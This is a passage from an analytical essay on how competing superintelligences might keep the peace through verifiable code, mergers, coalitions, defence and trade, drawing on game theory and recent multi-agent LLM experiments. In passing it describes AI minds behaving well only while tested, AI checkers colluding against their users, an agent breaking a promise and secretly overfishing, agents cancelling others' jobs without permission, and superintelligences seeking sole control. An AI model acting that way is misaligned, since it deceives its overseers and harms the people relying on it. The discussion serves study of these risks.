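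Ćirković's most useful objection is that Torres treats every distance alike. Messages cross the solar system in minutes or hours, so a common government could work there, even though attacks would be quick and hard to evade. Nobody could govern across the distances between galaxies, but attacks would rarely be worthwhile. The most dangerous distances may be those between neighbouring stars. An order takes years to arrive there, and a colony can change a great deal in the meantime, but a rock travelling at half the speed of light can reach a planet within a decade.

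## Arrangements the three leave out

Superintelligences on Earth, or around neighbouring stars, may be too close together for dispersal to protect them and too evenly matched for one to dominate. Instead of relying on mutual assured destruction, they could make binding promises, merge, unite against any attacker, build defences that work at close range, or trade. Merger is a form of dominance, and a coalition can become dominant, but binding promises, close-range defences and trade are routes to peace that the three leave out.

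### Promises a rival can check

Fearon's commitment problem arises because a promise does not bind an actor that later grows stronger. Human leaders cannot read a rival's mind to check whether the rival will keep a promise, but AI systems might be able to read each other's code.

The usual illustration is a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two actors must choose at the same moment whether to hold back or attack. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both attack, each gets 1. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. An actor gets more points by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 point each instead of 3.

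In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed the game so that each player submits a program, which can read the other player's program and chooses whether to attack. One program holds back if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. If both players submit it, both hold back and get 3. A player that submitted anything else would be attacked and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only its own.

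The idea also works with more than two players. If one player's program differs, all the others' programs switch to punishing that player. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can support any outcome that gives every player at least what it could secure with all the others working against it.

Peace is possible when programs can read each other's code, but it isn't guaranteed. If one program always attacks, the other's best reply is to attack too, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

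An arrangement that requires identical programs is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program would be enough to start a fight, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Superintelligences from different developers would not have identical code.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a sturdier program, which holds back only if it can prove that the other program will hold back too, so it never holds back against an attacker. Although each program's decision depends on the other's, mathematicians have shown that two such programs will find the proofs they need if they can search through long enough proofs.

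Another approach is to simulate the other program and copy what it does. Two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a solution in which each program, in a small fraction of cases, holds back without simulating the other. If that fraction is 5%, a chain of simulations lasts about 20 steps on average and ends with both sides holding back. An actor that always attacked would face a program that holds back 5% of the time and would get 1.2 on average, much less than the 3 it would get by holding back. With three players, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the number of simulations nearly doubles at each step.

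### Swapped code and unreadable minds

In Tennenholtz's game, a shared computer runs the programs that the players submit, but superintelligences might have no such computer. Without one, an actor could show its rival a peaceful program and then run a different one, so the rival would have to inspect the hardware as well as the code. The rival would also have to know where all the hardware was, because even if the code it inspected ruled out an attack, the actor could have hidden a second AI in a mine.

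A superintelligence's mind may also be too complex to check. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs for playing repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time. An actor deciding whether to disarm would need to be much surer than that about a mind far more complicated than these programs.

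A rival can simulate a mind without understanding its code, but the simulation shows only how the mind behaves in the situations the rival has tried. A mind that recognised that it was being tested could behave well until the real decision came.

The actors could avoid exposing their whole minds by putting their weapons under the control of a simple program that both had checked, on machines that both could inspect. Partial knowledge may also be useful. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, programs cooperated more as they received more information about each other. The researchers warn that AI systems meant to check one another's work could also cooperate against the people relying on them.

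These agreements have no ruler, so they are not a form of dominance. Like MAD, they rely on the threat of punishment, but the threat takes effect when the rival reads the code, before anyone has attacked. The actors may therefore not need weapons that can survive a first strike, as long as nobody can attack from outside the agreement.

### Merging into one agent

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining model to conflict between humans and AIs. Two superintelligences would make the most complete bargain by replacing themselves with a single agent that pursued both their goals.

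Suppose one actor wants sunlight and values the inner solar system at 80 and the outer at 20. The other wants cold places for its computers and values the inner system at 20 and the outer at 80. Each has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything, so war is worth 40 to each. A merged agent that gave the two goals equal weight would use the inner system for the first goal and the outer system for the second, so each goal would get 80.

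A treaty could divide the solar system in the same way, but unlike a merger, it would leave separate actors. Each would have to keep guarding the border and might break the treaty once it was strong enough.

The actors would have to choose the compromise carefully. If both value all territory equally, and the merged agent simply maximises a weighted sum of their goals, weights of 51% and 49% would give everything to the first goal. Every piece of territory would count for slightly more there. One solution is for the merged agent to maximise

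a ln(x) + (1 − a) ln(1 − x)

where x is the share of territory used for the first goal and a is that goal's weight. The logarithms make each extra piece of territory worth less than the one before, and the best choice is x = a. An actor with a 60% chance of winning the war would expect 48% of the territory from fighting, and its rival would expect 32%. With weights of 60% and 40%, both do better by merging.

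The actors might still disagree about the weights, since each has reason to exaggerate its strength. They would also need to confirm that the new agent had the agreed goals and that no old copy was still running. Readable code raises the same inspection problem, but here the actors might have to solve it only once.

If every actor joined a merger, the result would be a singleton, so a complete merger is a form of dominance in which the actors share control. Nobody has to lose a war first. The singleton's goals could still drift, and anyone left out of the deal would depend on its goodwill. If a tenth of the superintelligences shared humanity's values, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, and all were equally strong, a merger would give those values about a tenth of the weight.

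### A coalition against attackers

Suppose five superintelligences agree that if one of them attacks another, the remaining three will punish the attacker. This can deter an attack even if the victim would be destroyed and unable to retaliate, because the threat of punishment from the other three keeps L high in the attack inequality.

The weakness of this arrangement is that punishing an attacker takes resources, and each member would prefer the others to do it. Suppose stopping the attacker would take 20 units of resources, while leaving it unpunished would give each of the three bystanders an expected loss of 12 units, because it might attack them next. Together they would avoid losing 36 units by using 20. But none would act alone, because it would use 20 units to save itself 12, and each would prefer the other two to split the 20 between them. The attacker could also offer one of them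 part of what it had captured.

Small AI societies have had trouble with cheats. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a simulated fishery in which four cooperative AI agents shared the fish with a fifth that had been given antisocial training. In one run, the fifth agent caught 30 tons in the first month while the others caught 10 each. When they objected, it promised to keep to 10 tons but privately planned to take 12. No group with such an agent kept the fishery going for the full 12 months.

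Punishment did not reliably help in another experiment. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) had agents contribute to a common fund and let them spend points on punishing one another. Across 11 models, those that punished most tended to have the largest falls in contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.84. The two models that never punished did not change their contributions. Punishment may have discouraged cooperation, or the models may have punished more because cooperation was already failing.

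A standing force could make punishment more reliable. Goldstein imagines AIs paying for police to protect them from rogue humans and other AIs. The police might grow strong enough to resist small countries, and the AIs funding them might then collect taxes by force. At some point such a body would be a government. If it could also stop any member from challenging it, it would be a singleton.

A looser coalition, whose members decide each time whether to fight, works more like MAD. It makes the victim's survival less important, but the other members must be willing to take risks on the victim's behalf. They must also know who attacked, and the attacker must be unable to disarm all four rivals at once.

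### Strong defence at close range

Security specialists often describe a defender's dilemma, in which a defender has to stop every attack but an attacker has to succeed only once. The IRA made the same point in 1984, after its bomb in Brighton failed to kill Margaret Thatcher.

Richard Bejtlich, a computer-security writer, pointed out in 2009 that intruders have a dilemma too, because they usually have to take many steps inside a network and the defender may need to notice only one. David Bianco, another security specialist, calls this the attacker's dilemma. If an attack takes 20 steps and the defender has an independent 10% chance of noticing each, the attacker has a 12% chance of finishing unseen.

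A 2026 argument extends this from computer networks to relations between states and other rivals. According to this argument, defenders can deliberately create an attacker's dilemma by making detection likely and ensuring that an attacker has a lot to lose. Detection is an especially good deterrent if larger, more dangerous attacks are easier to notice. A large plot also involves more people, any of whom might expose it. But superintelligences that used loyal copies of themselves would have less to fear from leaks.

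Strong defence, unlike dispersal, can work between neighbours. Secure software, buried power lines and spare factories lower p, the attacker's chance of success, without putting millions of miles between the two sides. Strong defence also differs from MAD, because an actor that cannot be conquered does not have to threaten anyone.

Hardened infrastructure can weaken MAD, however, because it also protects an attacker from retaliation. With the values used earlier for MAD, an actor that feared no retaliation would attack if its chance of success was above 55%. The threat of retaliation raised that threshold to 95.9%. Defences that kept the chance of success at 12% would be more than enough to deter an attack without that threat, but if they only reduced it to 60%, the actors would have been safer under MAD.

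Defence can probably improve the most in software. Developers can prove mathematically that a program lacks certain kinds of flaw, and AI is making such proofs much easier to produce. But a proof covers only the properties somebody thought to state, and it cannot protect the computers from a missile. The attacker's dilemma also depends on the defender being able to survive the first blow and watch everywhere an attack might come from. A superintelligence could build new weapons underground or in space and attack as soon as they were ready, so the defender might notice the attack too late to stop it.

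### Trade and law

The other way to prevent an attack is to make peace more valuable. In the example above, if trade raised the value of peace from 50 to 80, an actor with no fear of retaliation would need an 85% chance of success before attacking, instead of 55%.

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib apply this idea to humans and AIs whose goals conflict. They argue that the two sides start in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does best by permanently disarming or destroying the other. They think a law against needlessly harming AIs would do little to change this, and propose instead to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. The two sides could then begin with small trades, and each would lose the benefits of future trade if it went to war.

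Salib argues that humans could still sell their labor to an AI that could do every job better. The argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone less capable can make sense if your own time is better spent on something else. Suppose there is an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers, its supply of chips is limited, and repairing a server would take as much computing power as finding 1,000 primes. If a human did the repair in exchange for a vaccine that took only ten primes' worth of computing power to design, the AI could find 990 more primes than if it did the repair itself.

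Critics reply that an AI could keep adding chips and robots until it no longer needed the human. Comparative advantage means hiring a human is worthwhile at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on. If the land that feeds a person could power robots that did far more work, the AI would rather use the land for robots.

Salib accepts that there are no guarantees and that much depends on what limits the AI's growth. Humans might do well for a long time if the AI is short of chips, but might not if the cheapest way for it to get more energy is to cover Earth in solar panels. Salib compares the good case to South Korea, where trade with the much richer United States raised incomes even in industries that export nothing. Humans could own a tiny share of an enormous economy and still be far richer than they are today.

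Humans would also have to keep their property. An AI that could take it would have little reason to pay for anything, unless it cared about humans or feared whoever enforced the law. Goldstein's paper on war is about AIs of roughly human-level power, and he writes that models of strategic conflict do not apply to "humans who step on ant-hills".

The argument for trade is therefore stronger between superintelligences of similar power. They might make most things for themselves, but they could still exchange discoveries, or trade energy for materials. Trade would discourage conflict only while they expected it to continue. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914, and a superintelligence that expects to control everything soon has little reason to keep trading.

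Law could also limit the damage if a war started. Human armies sometimes respect borders or spare cities, because both sides have them and each expects the other to do the same. Goldstein doubts that humans and AIs would find such rules easily, since AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory. Two superintelligences would have more in common and might, for example, agree to spare each other's backups.

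Trade differs from the three main arrangements because it increases S, the value of leaving things as they are. It probably cannot keep the peace by itself when sole control is worth much more than any trade, but it makes every other arrangement easier to maintain.

### Experiments on cooperation between AI agents

Several recent experiments test whether AI agents can cooperate, and on what terms. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play four games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, with each model told to maximise its own points. It then added different ways of supporting cooperation and scored the results from 0% (the payoff if everyone acts selfishly) to 100% (if everyone cooperates). It also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best.

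| What the agents had | Average score | Score after users switched |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 7% | 2% |
| Records of how new partners had behaved | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that could play for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with binding payments | 80% | 100% |

The results suggest that selfish agents can cooperate well under the right rules, and that competition between models can make them more cooperative. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) likewise found that agents tended to cooperate when they played several rounds and could both gain. One of its games was a market in which rival firms choose how much to produce, where cooperation between sellers usually means higher prices for buyers.

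Promises worked less well than contracts enforced by code in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested six models on 80 boards of a game in which two players needed coloured chips to cross squares and could promise to supply chips for each other's moves. The models broke 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract and in 79% with a contract that the game's code carried out automatically. When the contract stayed in ordinary language and another model interpreted it, both reached the goal in only 46% of games, partly because the players relied on the contract too much and made fewer other trades.

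Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had AI agents write programs to play against each other, with nine chances to revise them after seeing the opponent's latest code. Agents told to deceive gained little over their opponents. But in a simulation where successful types of agent spread, readable code did not always favour honesty. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a game about collecting coins, agents whose only goal was to maximise their own score drove out both.

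Agents can also fail to cooperate when none of them is trying to cheat. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where several people's requests competed for something shared, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared a single agent serving everyone with a team with one agent per person. In the computing scenarios, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. A team of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% if they could send messages and 7% if they could not.

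Larger teams were often passive. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Some other models instead cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run.

The single agent resembles a merged superintelligence, but its lead over the teams is limited evidence for merger because simple changes removed much of it. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Identical agents also tend to make identical choices, which is a problem when they need to do different things. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), giving each of nine agents a different number helped them share out eight jobs. Groups of one model completed 7.25 jobs on average with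 different numbers, 6 with no numbers and 5.12 when every agent had the same number.

These experiments reveal very little about superintelligences. The models were far less capable, played for points or worked on office tasks, and could not permanently destroy one another. None could grow so strong during a game that it no longer needed the others. The best results came from contracts enforced by the researchers' software, which the players could not attack. Superintelligences would have to build their own enforcement system and stop any one of them from seizing control of it.
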